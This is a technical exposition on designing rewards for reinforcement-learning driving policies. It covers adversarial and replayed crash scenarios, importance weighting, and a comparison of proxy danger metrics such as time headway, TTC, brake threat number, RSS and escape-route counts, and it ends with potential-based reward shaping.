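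A stronger adversary does not always make training more effective. Ding and colleagues warn that searches for the worst case can find scenarios that almost never happen on real roads, such as a car that deliberately rushes at the automated one. If no driver could avoid the accident, all eight trajectories in a group crash and the policy learns nothing from them. For GRPO with AM as the score, the ideal adversary makes the automated car crash about half the time, so the adversary has to become stronger as the policy improves.

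*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) trains the driving policy against an adversary that disturbs what the car observes instead of controlling the traffic. The adversary concentrates on the few moments when a disturbance is most dangerous. The policy learns to balance safety with efficiency, while the adversary is trained only to cause safety failures. If the adversary were rewarded for any drop in the policy's total reward, it could succeed by making the ride slow or uncomfortable. The resulting policy should cope better with sensor errors, but it may not learn to handle a dangerous cut-in.

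### Returning to past failures

The policy's crashes are the simplest source of dangerous scenes. The simulator saves the scene from a few seconds before each crash and starts some later episodes from there. The current policy has to drive these scenes again, because its actions may now differ from the recorded ones. Suppose half of the groups start from saved scenes, where the car still crashes one time in ten, and the other half start from ordinary scenes, where it crashes one time in a thousand. About 29% of all groups then contain a crash, compared with 0.8% without the saved scenes.

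The starting scenes don't have to come from actual crashes. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), which uses a form of dense reinforcement learning to train test traffic, starts each episode from a state where a crash is possible according to its models. Yongzhi Liu (2026), in *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, proposes a scenario library that also includes near misses, lane departures and uncomfortable manoeuvres. A weighted sum of risk measures, including TTC and the smallest distance, determines which scenarios to replay or vary first. The weights then influence which scenarios the policy trains on, even if its reward isn't based on them.

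A saved scene becomes less useful as the policy learns to handle it. Once the car crashes there only one time in a thousand, groups that start from it are as wasteful as ordinary ones, so the designer has to keep measuring the crash rate and replacing old scenes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through RARE* (2025) does this by alternating training with safety evaluations. It restarts episodes from earlier states, chosen by an estimate of how far the policy falls short in each.

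Fixing old failures can also cause new ones. Henry Liu, who directs Mcity and co-wrote the papers on dense reinforcement learning and the curse of rarity, calls this the "seesaw problem". University of Michigan Engineering quotes him as saying that developers train on variations of a problem until it is solved, then later find another side of it or a completely new problem. A designer who replays only crashes would not notice the new failures, so some episodes should still come from ordinary traffic.

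### Restoring the accident rate of the road

All three remedies make accidents more common in the training data than on the road. This can make a policy too cautious if its score also rewards progress.

Suppose a car follows a leader that either drives normally or brakes hard. On the road, the leader brakes hard in one of every 1,000 scenarios, but the designer trains on equal numbers of both types. The car cannot tell in advance which type it is in, and it crashes only if the leader brakes hard. Its score is its progress, minus 1,000 if it crashes.

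| Choice | Progress | Crashes when the leader brakes hard | Average score on the road | Average score in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-second gap | 1 | 20% | 0.80 | −99 |
| Two-second gap | 0.9 | 2% | 0.88 | −9.1 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Hard braking is 500 times as common in training as on the road, so the best choice in training is to stay parked, even though the two-second gap is best on the road. These numbers are invented, and a real policy might overreact much less, but the change in frequencies would still make it too cautious.

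Importance weights correct this. Each scenario's weight is its probability on the road divided by its probability in training:

w = P(scenario on the road) / q(scenario in training)

Normal driving gets a weight of 0.999/0.5, or 1.998, and hard braking gets 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. With the two-second gap, normal scenarios score 0.9 and hard-braking scenarios average 0.9 − 20, or −19.1. The weighted average is 0.5 × 1.998 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.002 × (−19.1) = 0.88, the same as the average on the road. In training, the algorithm multiplies each scenario's contribution to the gradient by its weight.

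Even after weighting, the extra accidents make the crash total less variable. In 100,000 training scenarios with the two-second gap, about 1,000 end in a crash, and each counts as 0.002 of a crash. In 100,000 scenarios drawn from ordinary traffic, about two would end in a crash, and each would count in full. The expected total is two in both cases, but it typically varies by chance by about 3% in the first case and 70% in the second.

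How much the weights matter depends on what the car can observe. If it could detect in advance that the car ahead was about to brake, it could learn a separate response for each type of scenario, and the scenarios' frequencies would matter much less. If AM were the whole score, a policy of staying parked would score perfectly with or without the weights.

In GRPO, all trajectories in a group start from the same scene, so in this example they would have the same weight if each group contained only one type of scenario. Multiplying their scores by that weight would then have no effect, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the weight. The designer has to multiply the advantages by the weight instead, and should leave out the division because it also changes how much each group counts.

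Dense learning can cause the same bias in another way. On an empty road, the car's speed doesn't affect whether it crashes, but it does affect progress. A filter based only on accidents drops these steps, so the policy loses much of what it could learn about making progress. The proof by Feng and colleagues doesn't cover dropping them, because they are critical once progress is part of the score. To correct this bias, a designer could keep a random 1% of the steps that the filter would drop and give each a weight of 100.

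Feng and colleagues use importance weights to correct their test results. In the highway tests, the car crashed in 0.32% of drives among the trained traffic and 0.000016% among ordinary traffic, so each crash among the trained traffic must count, on average, as about a twenty-thousandth of a crash. To weight a drive, they divide each manoeuvre's probability in ordinary traffic by its probability in the trained traffic, then multiply these ratios together. The product can become extreme. If the trained traffic makes 50 choices, each twice as likely as in ordinary traffic, the weight is 0.5⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. A few drives with much larger weights can then dominate the average. Liu and Feng note that importance sampling can be very inefficient in complex scenarios for this reason. Feng and colleagues limit the problem by letting only selected vehicles depart from normal behaviour, and only at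 selected moments.

Weighting also cannot make up for a kind of accident that never appears in training, so every scenario that could lead to a crash on the road needs some chance of being sampled. The designer has to know how often each scenario happens on the road, which Feng and colleagues estimated from large recordings of ordinary driving. The cyclist placements in *Learning to Collide* come without such frequencies, so a designer would need a model of where real cyclists ride before using those placements to train a driving policy.

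## Estimating danger from the current scene

When accidents are rare, a designer can reward a proxy, which gives the learner a number for every scene, whether or not an accident follows. For AM, the ideal proxy is the probability that the drive will end in an accident:

p(s) = P(AM = 1, given scene s and policy π)

The quantity p(s) is the undiscounted value of the scene under the first-collision reward, with the sign reversed. An algorithm needs crashes to learn this value, but a proxy can estimate it roughly before the first crash.

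The probability p(s) is defined for a given policy, so it can change during training even if the scene stays the same. A car that brakes as soon as the car ahead does may be safe at a distance where one that reacts more slowly would crash. p(s) also depends on how often other drivers brake hard, swerve or run a red light.

Scene-level metrics replace both the policy and the other drivers with a fixed prediction model. For example, TTC at constant speed assumes that nobody reacts to anything, while required deceleration assumes that the car brakes exactly as hard as needed from this moment on. Most policies behave in a way that falls between these two assumptions. Jurj and colleagues point out that a prediction model usually fixes a single future for everyone, whereas in training the other road users often behave at random and the trained car's behaviour keeps changing. They treat the prediction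 model and the behaviour in training as separate, and leave open whether a designer should merge them.

### Two scenes to compare

In the closing scene, a car drives at 20 m/s behind a leader at 15 m/s, with a gap of 30 metres. In the tailgating scene, both cars drive at 20 m/s with a gap of 5 metres.

Suppose the leader in the tailgating scene suddenly brakes at 8 m/s², and the follower does the same one second later. Each car takes 25 metres to stop once it brakes, but the follower travels 20 metres before braking, so it needs a gap of 20 metres to avoid a crash. With a gap of 5 metres, it hits the leader after 1.1 seconds, at a closing speed of 8 m/s. The same braking also causes a crash in the closing scene, where the follower needs a gap of 30.9 metres and has 30. It hits the stopped leader at 3.9 m/s.

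The difference between the scenes is clearer when the leader brakes more gently. If the follower still reacts after one second and can brake at 8 m/s², it crashes in the tailgating scene whenever the leader brakes harder than 4.4 m/s², but in the closing scene only when the leader brakes harder than 7.5 m/s². If one leader in 1,000 is about to brake harder than 4.4 m/s² and one in 20,000 harder than 7.5 m/s², and nothing else can go wrong, p(s) is 0.1% in the tailgating scene and 0.005% in the closing scene. These frequencies are invented, but any realistic ones would make the tailgating scene more dangerous. Several common metrics instead rank the closing scene as more dangerous.

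### Gaps and times

Headway is the gap. Because a safe gap depends on speed, Jurj and colleagues suggest penalising the difference between the actual gap and a target gap, in metres, of half the speed in km/h. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the target is 36 metres. The gap is 6 metres short of the target in the closing scene and 31 metres short in the tailgating scene.

Time headway (THW) is the time until the follower reaches the point where the leader is now. With the gap d and the follower's speed v₁ held constant,

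THW = d / v₁

This gives 1.5 seconds for the closing scene and 0.25 seconds for the tailgating scene. The leader's speed doesn't appear in the formula, which is why THW works for tailgating. If two cars have the same speed and brakes, the follower can avoid a crash only if its THW is at least its reaction time. Westhofen lists legal values that follow similar reasoning. Germany recommends 1.8 seconds and fines drivers below 0.9, while Austria recommends 2 seconds and fines drivers below 0.4.

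Jurj and colleagues call the deviation from a time headway (THW) of 2 seconds an interesting candidate for a reward term. This term penalises a THW of 3 seconds as much as one of 1 second, so it encourages the car to keep up with the vehicle ahead as well as to keep a safe distance. They also suggest adding a minimum headway in metres, because at walking pace a THW of 2 seconds is a gap of only 2 or 3 metres.

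TTC divides the gap by the closing speed:

TTC = d / (v₁ − v₂) if v₁ > v₂, otherwise infinite

TTC is 6 seconds in the closing scene and infinite in the tailgating scene, so it ranks the safer scene as more dangerous. Jurj and colleagues are sceptical of TTC as a reward. They argue that if an infinite TTC is best, every action that leads to one looks equally good, and training may not converge. They would use TTC only in very challenging situations, where every manoeuvre leads to a finite TTC and the car has to brake to avoid the collision.

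*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) takes a more favourable view of TTC. It describes a common reward that is zero when TTC is above a threshold and a penalty below it, either constant or proportional to 1/TTC. It reports that TTC is considered more suitable than headway or distance, because a small TTC almost always calls for an immediate response, while a small gap may be harmless. However, with a threshold of 3 seconds, neither example scene receives a penalty.

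The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different errors. A low TTC is seldom a false alarm, but a scene with an infinite TTC can still be dangerous. The objection about convergence is also weaker than it sounds. Two actions with the same immediate penalty can have different values, because a car that stays 5 metres behind its leader will have a low TTC whenever the leader brakes. The policy can learn this difference if leaders brake often enough in training.

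Potential time to collision (PTTC) can also solve the problem, because it assumes that the leader brakes steadily while the follower holds its speed. With braking of 8 m/s², PTTC is 2.2 seconds in the closing scene and 1.1 seconds in the tailgating scene, so it correctly ranks tailgating as more dangerous. PTTC is always finite because a braking leader guarantees a predicted collision. This follows from the derivation by Jurj and colleagues, although they write that PTTC shares the problems of TTC. The designer only has to use an assumed braking rate, because a formula that used the leader's actual braking would give no warning while the leader cruises.

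Westhofen and colleagues explain another weakness of TTC at intersections. If the prediction model treats cars as points, a collision requires both points to be in the same place at the same instant. For example, suppose two cars are each 20 metres from where their paths cross, one driving at 10 m/s and the other at 10.5 m/s. When the slower car reaches the crossing point, the faster one is a metre past it. Real cars would collide, but the points don't meet, so TTC is infinite. Predicting the movement of whole car bodies fixes this case. Another remedy is to predict several possible trajectories for each car.

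### How hard the car must brake

The required deceleration is the constant braking that just avoids a collision. If the leader holds its speed, it is

a(req) = (v₁ − v₂)² / 2d if v₁ > v₂, otherwise 0

The closing scene requires a deceleration of 0.42 m/s², about as much as lifting off the accelerator. The required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so for the same TTC, a higher closing speed requires harder braking. Jurj and colleagues accept the metric as a reward term that penalises high values, especially those beyond what the brakes can deliver. The signs in Westhofen's version for an accelerating leader need checking before use, because the formula as printed gives zero whenever the leader's speed is constant.

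In the tailgating scene, the required deceleration is zero until the leader brakes. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the follower must immediately brake at 6.7 m/s². If it waits one second, it would need 40 m/s², about five times what a car's brakes can deliver. The metric therefore gives no warning while the follower still has time to open the gap.

Deceleration to safety time (DST) tries to add a margin. It is the braking needed to end up at the leader's speed with a chosen time gap t:

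DST = (v₁ − v₂)² / 2(d − v₂t)

With a time gap of 1.5 seconds, DST is 1.7 m/s² in the closing scene. If the gap is 20 metres instead of 30, the car is already too close and DST becomes −5 m/s², which means the car should accelerate. A reward that penalised high DST would therefore favour the more dangerous gap. Jurj and colleagues work through six cases and conclude that DST is meaningful only if the follower is faster than the leader and still outside the safety gap. They would have to redefine it for general use.

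The brake threat number (BTN) compares the required deceleration with the strongest braking available:

BTN = a(req) / a(max)

If BTN is 1 or above and the prediction is right, braking alone cannot prevent the collision. With brakes that can deliver 8 m/s², BTN is 0.05 in the closing scene and 0 in the tailgating scene. Jurj and colleagues consider BTN usable as a penalty, but only with a term that rewards moving forward, because BTN is zero whether the car keeps pace or falls far behind. They suggest V · (1 − BTN), where V rewards speed. If V is the speed in m/s, the combined term is 19.0 in the closing scene and 20 in the tailgating scene, so it still favours tailgating.

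A car with a BTN above 1 may still be able to avoid a crash by steering. If a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s with a TTC of 1 second, it would have to brake at 10 m/s². To move 1.8 metres sideways in the same second, it would need only 3.6 m/s² of lateral acceleration. Westhofen notes that human drivers seldom choose to steer in such situations, although steering is often the better option for an automated car. The steer threat number covers this case by dividing the required lateral acceleration by the available lateral acceleration.

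### Assuming the worst about the leader

RSS, the set of safe-driving rules behind the dangerous-situation flag, asks for a gap that is large enough even if the leader brakes as hard as possible. With a reaction time ρ and braking limits b₁ for the follower and b₂ for the leader, a simple version of the safe gap is

d(safe) = v₁ρ + v₁² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂

This calculation gives the 20 metres in the tailgating scene. The full rule is stricter because it also assumes the follower may accelerate until it reacts and then brake only gently. With acceleration of 2 m/s² during the one-second delay and gentle braking of 4 m/s², the safe gap grows to 56.5 metres, so the choice of limits can nearly triple it.

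The designer can penalise the shortfall, d(safe) minus the actual gap, which answers Jurj and colleagues' objection that the RSS flag doesn't show how far a gap falls short. With the simple formula, the shortfall is 0.9 metres in the closing scene and 15 metres in the tailgating scene. Abouelazm and colleagues think RSS could help define safety more transparently, but found no leading reinforcement-learning method that used it in a reward. Westhofen cites work showing that RSS misses some cases involving braking manoeuvres, slippery surfaces and slopes, as well as uncertainty in what the car perceives.

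Worst time to collision is the earliest time at which two cars could collide, given all physically possible movements of both. Westhofen rates its ability to detect danger as almost perfect and its ability to recognise harmless scenes as low. Used as a reward, it would penalise a policy for driving past almost any other car, because every driver could in theory swerve into its path.

### Risk fields

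A potential field assigns every position on the road a value, which is high near other vehicles and road edges and low in the middle of a free lane. The designer writes one function for each kind of object and adds them up. Jurj and colleagues count these functions, together with headway and THW, among the metrics best suited to a reward. Their car potential rises faster and faster as the distance shrinks, so it penalises short distances more strongly than headway does. They warn that a reward should allow for cars waiting at a traffic light, which are naturally close together.

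Yongzhi Liu, whose scenario library appeared earlier, uses a recent version of the idea. His field combines risks from obstacles, lane position, road edges and discomfort. For another vehicle at distance d, with a relative-speed term Δv, the obstacle risk is

R = exp(−d² / 2σ²) · (1 + λΔv)

The constant σ sets how far the risk extends, and λ sets how much relative speed matters. At every step, the reward subtracts the field's value around the car and separate penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Liu reports that training was steadier than with several baselines.

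With σ at 10 metres and λ at 0.1, the obstacle risk is 0.017 in the closing scene and 0.88 in the tailgating scene, 53 times as high. With σ at 20 metres, the values are 0.49 and 0.97, and the ratio falls to 2. Liu recommends calibrating such constants from traffic rules, vehicle limits and accident statistics. But whatever their values, a car standing 5 metres behind another at a red light has the same obstacle risk as one tailgating at 20 m/s, because the formula includes relative speed but not the car's own speed.

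The safety potential from Nvidia's Safety Force Field compares how long each car needs to stop with how soon the cars' paths would meet. Westhofen describes it as a measure of how unsafe a situation is, so low values are better. Jurj and colleagues treat high values as desirable and would add the potential to the reward unchanged. That would reward danger, so a designer should subtract the potential instead.

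The table shows how the estimates rank the two scenes. Higher values of deceleration, BTN, the shortfall and the obstacle risk indicate more danger, as do lower values of the other estimates.

| Estimate | Assumption about the future | Closing scene | Tailgating scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headway | None | 30 m | 5 m |
| THW | The follower holds its speed | 1.5 s | 0.25 s |
| TTC | Both hold their speed | 6 s | Infinite |
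| PTTC | The leader brakes at 8 m/s² | 2.2 s | 1.1 s |
| Required deceleration | The leader holds its speed | 0.42 m/s² | 0 |
| BTN | The same, with brakes of 8 m/s² | 0.05 | 0 |
| Shortfall from the safe gap | Both brake at 8 m/s², the follower 1 s later | 0.9 m | 15 m |
| Obstacle risk, σ = 10 m | None | 0.017 | 0.88 |

TTC, required deceleration and BTN get the ranking wrong, and all three assume that the leader will hold its speed.

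These estimates also leave out most of what determines the harm in a crash. Delta-v, the change in a car's speed during the impact, is closely linked to injuries. When two cars of equal mass collide in line, delta-v is half the closing speed. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², delta-v is 4 m/s in the tailgating scene and 1.9 m/s in the closing scene. Westhofen quotes a formula in which the probability of a death is proportional to the fourth power of delta-v. By this formula, the tailgating crash is about 18 times as likely to be fatal, though both probabilities are below one in a thousand. Jurj and colleagues suggest using delta-v to weight penalties for near collisions.

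### Simulating many futures

Collision probability by Monte Carlo (P-MC) replaces the single predicted future with many random ones. The simulator copies the current scene, draws plausible control inputs for every road user, plays each copy forward for a few seconds, and counts the collisions:

P-MC(s) ≈ futures with a collision / futures simulated

The original method assigns higher probability to inputs that lead to more desirable paths, and also counts entering an area that isn't drivable as a collision. Jurj and colleagues propose replacing the distribution of the trained car's inputs with the current policy. P-MC then estimates the ideal proxy p(s), but only over the next few seconds, and the estimate depends on a realistic model of the other drivers. The researchers consider P-MC a reasonable reward term, but warn that it becomes harder to calculate if the car can choose any acceleration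 instead of one from a short list.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Estimating a probability of 30% with a typical error of a tenth of its value takes about 230 simulated futures. Estimating a probability of 0.1% with the same relative error takes about 100,000, and a one-minute drive has 600 scenes. A designer can avoid most of this computation by running P-MC only in scenes that a faster test marks as possibly dangerous. That test must catch tailgating, as THW does.

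### Learning the estimate from past drives

A safety critic is a neural network that estimates p(s) from experience. The simplest way to train one is to label every scene of a finished drive with the drive's AM and train the network to predict that label. If 30 of 1,000 similar scenes came from drives that ended in a crash, the network's output for such scenes should be close to 0.03.

The critic can also learn one step at a time. Its target is 1 if the car crashes at the next step, 0 if the drive ends safely there, and otherwise its own estimate for the next scene. A value function satisfies the same relation for AM. However, the critic predicts only accidents, while an ordinary value function combines them with progress and comfort. A designer can therefore use the critic's output as a penalty, or to reject dangerous actions, without changing the rest of the reward.

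A critic can account for dangers that a formula omits, such as a cyclist hidden behind a parked van. But it learns only from its training drives, so these must include enough crashes, and they need importance weights if crashes are more common in them than in ordinary driving.

Crashes from early in training can also bias the estimate. At first, the car may crash in 20% of the drives in which it comes within 5 metres of the car ahead at speed. After it learns to brake sooner, the figure may be 2%, but a critic trained on all the saved drives will predict something in between. The policy may then avoid these scenes, so the simulator produces no new drives to correct the estimate. Training the critic on recent drives and restarting the simulator from these scenes reduce the problem.

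### Counting escape routes

In 2024, Cui, Jha and colleagues, in *iPrism*, proposed a measure called the Safety-Threat Indicator (STI). It is based on how many ways out the car still has. An escape route is a trajectory over the next few seconds that hits nobody and stays on the road. With T for the escape routes in the actual scene and T₀ for those on the same road without other vehicles,

STI = (|T₀| − |T|) / |T₀|

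The total STI is 0 if the other vehicles block no escape routes and 1 if they leave none open. To measure one vehicle's share, the simulator removes only that vehicle and counts the routes again. For example, if the car has 100 routes on an empty road, 40 in the actual scene and 70 without the van beside it, the total STI is 0.6 and the van's own STI is 0.3. A vehicle can therefore add to the danger by blocking escape routes, even if it is not on a collision course.

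A car could follow infinitely many trajectories, so Cui and colleagues measure the volume of positions that it can safely reach. They divide the next few seconds into short steps, try different accelerations and steering angles at each, and discard every path that leads to a collision or off the road. To save time, they merge nearly identical states and try only extreme inputs. As they describe it, this faster version combines zero or maximum acceleration with three steering angles, so it doesn't explore braking as an escape. They say these shortcuts barely changed the results.

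Cui and colleagues used STI to train a controller that works alongside an existing driving program and overrides it in danger. The step reward is

r = α₀(1 − STI) + α₁ · progress + α₂ · intervention

where the last term is a penalty for every intervention. During training, they predicted the other vehicles' movements by assuming constant speed and turn rate. An STI calculation took 0.61 seconds on average, too slow for a car that must react within a tenth of a second. But only the reward needs STI. The trained controller chooses its action directly from camera images in 0.012 seconds. An expensive proxy can therefore still be practical if the car doesn't need it on the road.

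They tested the controller in the CARLA simulator on 1,000 dangerous scenarios of each type. In a ghost cut-in, a car in the next lane comes from behind and cuts in, while in a lead cut-in it starts ahead. The table shows how many of the original program's crashes each addition prevented.

| Scenario type | Crashes without help | Prevented, STI in the reward | Prevented, no STI in the reward | Prevented by TTC-based braking |
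|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost cut-in | 519 | 252 | 3 | 0 |
| Lead cut-in | 170 | 167 | 3 | 0 |
| Lead slowing down | 118 | 103 | 102 | 108 |

In cut-ins, nearly all of the improvement came from STI. Without it, the controller learned to intervene too early or too late. Braking based on TTC failed because TTC covers only vehicles already on a collision course. When the car ahead slowed down, STI made almost no difference, and the simple TTC rule did slightly better than the trained controller. In a fourth type of scenario, where a car hits the automated one from behind, a version of the controller that could also accelerate prevented 282 of 770 crashes.

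The controller also prevented between 61% and 86% of the crashes of a driving program it hadn't trained with, in each of the three scenario types in the table. But the tests favoured the controller in other ways. Cui and colleagues trained on one scenario of each type and tested on others of the same type, so the results don't show whether one controller could handle an unexpected mixture of types. Every scenario was also designed to be dangerous, and the crash counts don't show how often the controller would brake needlessly in ordinary traffic.

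### Judging a proxy before training

A designer can compare proxy metrics before training by checking how well they separate dangerous scenes from harmless ones. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous scenes that a metric marks as dangerous, and specificity is the share of harmless scenes that it leaves unmarked. Validity is whether the metric measures danger at all, and the best evidence for it is a comparison with real accidents.

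High specificity is especially important because dangerous scenes are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 scenes are dangerous, a metric with 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 60 dangerous scenes and 999 harmless ones, so 94% of the penalties fall on harmless driving. A metric with low sensitivity misses many dangerous scenes, and the reward doesn't discourage the dangers it misses.

Westhofen's entries rate each metric on these properties. The ratings are expert judgements, and many depend on the prediction model.

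| Metric | Sensitivity | Specificity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headway, THW | High | Low | Medium |
| TTC | Medium | High | Medium |
| Required deceleration | High | Medium | High, but considers only braking |
| BTN | High | High for human drivers | Better than required deceleration, but no empirical analysis available |
| RSS flag | High | Medium | High if the safe distances are right |
| Potential fields | Depends on the functions | Depends on the functions | No empirical analysis found |
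| P-MC | High with good models | High with good models | High with good models, but no empirical analysis available |

The ratings for THW and TTC match the example scenes and explain why reviewers disagree about them. The high sensitivity ratings for required deceleration and BTN need more careful interpretation. Westhofen rates required deceleration as highly sensitive because most critical situations require strong braking at some point. That helps an analyst find dangerous drives in a recording, but for a reward, it also matters when the metric rises. In the tailgating scene, required deceleration rises only after the leader brakes, which may be too late.

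Little evidence links even well-known metrics to accidents. In a 1978 study by Allen and colleagues that Westhofen cites, post-encroachment time had the strongest correlation with past collisions, but it was not statistically significant. The evidence for worst time to collision is experts' assessment of four scenarios. The Conflict Index did better, rising with the number of collisions across several intersections. Such studies mostly concern human drivers, whereas a policy in training can make mistakes that humans rarely make.

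Warning time is another common test, but it can mislead. Cui and colleagues measured how long each metric had continuously shown a non-zero risk before a crash. The average was 3.69 seconds for STI and 0.83 for TTC, although TTC warned earlier when the lead vehicle slowed down (3.30 seconds against 2.22). But they calculated STI here from the other vehicles' actual future movements, which no car could know. The test also doesn't count false alarms, so a metric that never falls to zero would score best. In Argoverse, a dataset of ordinary driving, the median STI for all vehicles together was 0.09. A non-zero STI therefore can't serve as an alarm, though a higher threshold might.

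Jurj and colleagues suggest that a policy that does well on one metric is very likely to do well on some others, so a designer can use only a few. The risk is that the chosen metrics all miss the same danger. In the tailgating scene, TTC, required deceleration and BTN all have their best possible values.

A simulator allows a better test than recorded traffic because the designer can use it to estimate p(s) directly. The designer picks perhaps 200 scenes covering the proxy's whole range, including some whose proxy value indicates perfect safety, and replays each 1,000 times with the current policy and random traffic. If the true probability of a crash is 1%, the estimate will typically be within about a third of a percentage point. The designer can then check whether scenes with worse proxy values lead to more crashes, and look closely at scenes where the proxy and the estimate disagree.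 The designer needs to repeat the test as training goes on, because the policy and the scenes it gets into both change.

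## How step penalties change the learned driving

A proxy can rank scenes correctly and still lead a car to learn bad driving, because training sums the proxy's values over hundreds of steps. Jurj and colleagues trained six cars, and the results show how much the learned driving depends on the choice of proxy and how it is used in the reward.

### Six cars behind one leader

The scenario is a straight urban road with one other vehicle, the leader, which starts 20 metres ahead. The leader accelerates at 90% of its capacity to half its top speed and brakes to a stop, then repeats this at 80% of its capacity. It stops roughly 200 and 600 metres down the road. The trained car has perfect radar, and its state is the gap, the difference in speed and its own speed. It learns by soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from stored experience and gives the policy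 a bonus for varying its actions. Each car trained for 10 million iterations.

Each of the six cars received the same penalty for a collision, plus a reward based on one proxy. In the table, d is the gap in metres and v is the car's speed as a fraction of its top speed. ATTC is a variant of time to collision that assumes the car keeps its current acceleration and the leader keeps its current speed.

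| Proxy | Reward at each step | Learned driving |
|---|---|---|
| Headway | 1 − (d − 50)²/2,500; above 50 m, the deduction is 50 times smaller | Gap swings around 50 m, but falls to about 5 m |
| THW | Minus a thousandth of the deviation from 2 s | Never closer than 20 m; holds 2 s only briefly |
| TTC | v − 1/TTC when closing in, otherwise v | Follows the leader; comes within about 10 m |
| PTTC | v − 1/PTTC | Barely moves |
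| ATTC | v − 1 if ATTC is below 2 s, otherwise v | Follows at a cautious distance |
| BTN | v · (1 − BTN) | Follows the leader; comes within about 5 m |

None of the cars hit the leader in the runs that Jurj and colleagues describe, so AM cannot distinguish them, even though they drive very differently. The headway car has a target gap of 50 metres but still comes within 5 metres of the leader because its reward ignores speed. It can reach the target gap while travelling much faster than the leader and still earn the full reward until the gap has already shrunk.

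The THW car kept the largest margin among the cars that followed closely, but not the two seconds it was meant to keep. The THW formula may be part of the reason. It treats a stationary car as moving at 0.1 metres per second, so a car waiting behind the stopped leader could reach the two-second target only by creeping forward until the gap was 20 centimetres.

Jurj and colleagues attribute the behaviour of the car that barely moved to its reward. PTTC grows with the gap to the leader, and they think the reward for speed was too small to make up for getting closer. But they also report that the car's throttle was completely random and that it had learned little. Poor learning seems the better explanation. Suppose the prediction model assumes the leader brakes at 8 m/s². A car that trails the leader by 100 metres at a quarter of its top speed has a PTTC of 5 seconds and earns 0.25 − 0.2, or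 0.05, per step. A car that stays at the start earns nothing for speed and still loses 0.08 per step when the leader has stopped 600 metres away. Following at a distance therefore earns more than standing still, unless the run continues for a long time after the last stop.

With this reward, though, the car can easily learn to stand still. The TTC and BTN penalties are zero unless the car is closing on the leader, and the ATTC penalty applies only within two seconds of a predicted collision. But PTTC is always finite, so the car is penalized at every step, and early in training it can reduce the penalty simply by letting the leader drive away.

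Only the headway, THW and PTTC cars did best on the metric in their own reward. No car was clearly best on TTC. The PTTC car, which barely moved, also beat the ATTC car on ATTC, and both cars had steadier BTN values than the car trained on BTN. Jurj and colleagues ranked the cars by the share of the leader's distance each covered, divided by a term for carbon dioxide emissions. The TTC car came first, followed closely by the BTN and headway cars. The PTTC car came last, though a designer looking only at the safety metrics might have picked it.

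### What one scenario can show

Jurj and colleagues added this training to their article in the corrected version of May 2023, so copies of the original 2022 version have no results for the six cars.

The experiment shows that the choice of reward can matter a great deal, as Jurj and colleagues conclude. It is much weaker evidence about which metric is best. The leader always drives the same way, so a car might fail if the leader braked harder or another vehicle cut in. Jurj and colleagues also describe only one trained car per reward and no repeats with other random seeds, so the PTTC car may have come from an unlucky training run.

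The rewards also differ in more than the metric, so the experiment compares six complete reward functions. Four of them include a bonus for speed, but the headway and THW rewards do not. The headway reward can reach 1 per step, while a THW that is off by one second reduces the reward by only 0.001. No car was trained on the collision penalty and speed bonus alone, so nobody can tell from the experiment whether any of the proxies made the driving safer.

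### Charging for the same danger many times

A proxy usually measures a danger that lasts for a while, and a step penalty counts that danger again at every step. Suppose a car approaches a parked van, and one time in ten a cyclist pulls out from behind it too late for the car to stop. The probability of an accident is 0.1 from when the van comes into view until the car has passed it, which takes two seconds, or 20 steps. The penalty for an accident is 1. If the designer also subtracts the accident probability at each step, the step penalties for driving past the van add up to 20 × 0.1, or 2, which is the penalty for two accidents, even though only one drive in ten has an accident.

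The car can lower its total penalty by spending less time in danger, even if it then has more accidents. For example, if it speeds up and passes the van in 10 steps, but now crashes 15% of the time, the step penalties fall to 1.5. Including accidents, the average total penalty is 1.65 at the higher speed and 2.1 at the normal speed, so training favours the policy that crashes more. The car can also avoid the penalties by stopping before the van comes into view. If the reward for finishing the drive is less than 1.65, stopping is the best choice, even though the average penalty for accidents alone would be only 0.1 at the normal speed.

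The estimate p(s) is the probability that the drive will end in an accident. If it is right at every step, the step penalties have the same effect, on average over many drives, as a single penalty of τ for an accident at step τ and no penalty for a safe drive. An accident at step 500 is therefore penalized ten times as heavily as one at step 50, so a policy can improve its score by having its accidents early.

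Shortening the forecast reduces this problem. If the proxy is the probability of a crash within the next 30 steps, each accident counts about 30 times, no matter how late it happens, so the designer can divide the penalty by 30 to recover roughly the accident rate. But this works only if the estimate reflects how the current policy and the other drivers behave, as a Monte Carlo simulation with the current policy might. A metric with a fixed prediction model also penalizes the policy for collisions that never happen, and dividing by a constant doesn't remove those penalties.

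Applying the penalty at every step is correct if the designer wants to reduce exposure. Time Exposed TTC, for instance, is the time spent below a TTC threshold, so four seconds should incur twice the penalty of two.

### Paying only for changes in danger

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, keeps the early warning but removes the repeated charges. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that gives each state a number. After each step from state s to state s′, the simulator adds

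F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. For a danger estimate, the natural potential is Φ(s) = −p(s), so the car pays when the danger rises and gets the money back when it falls.

Over an episode of n steps, the discounted extra rewards are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so these terms cancel. If the last potential is zero, the discounted extra rewards sum to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode started. The extra rewards therefore change every policy's return from that start by the same amount and don't affect which policy is better.

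The table applies this to the van, with γ at 1 and the normal speed.

| Event | Step penalty | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| The van comes into view | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Each of the next 19 steps | −0.1 | 0 |
| The car passes safely | 0 | +0.1 |
| The car crashes instead | −1 | −1 + 0.1 |
| Total for a safe drive | −2 | 0 |
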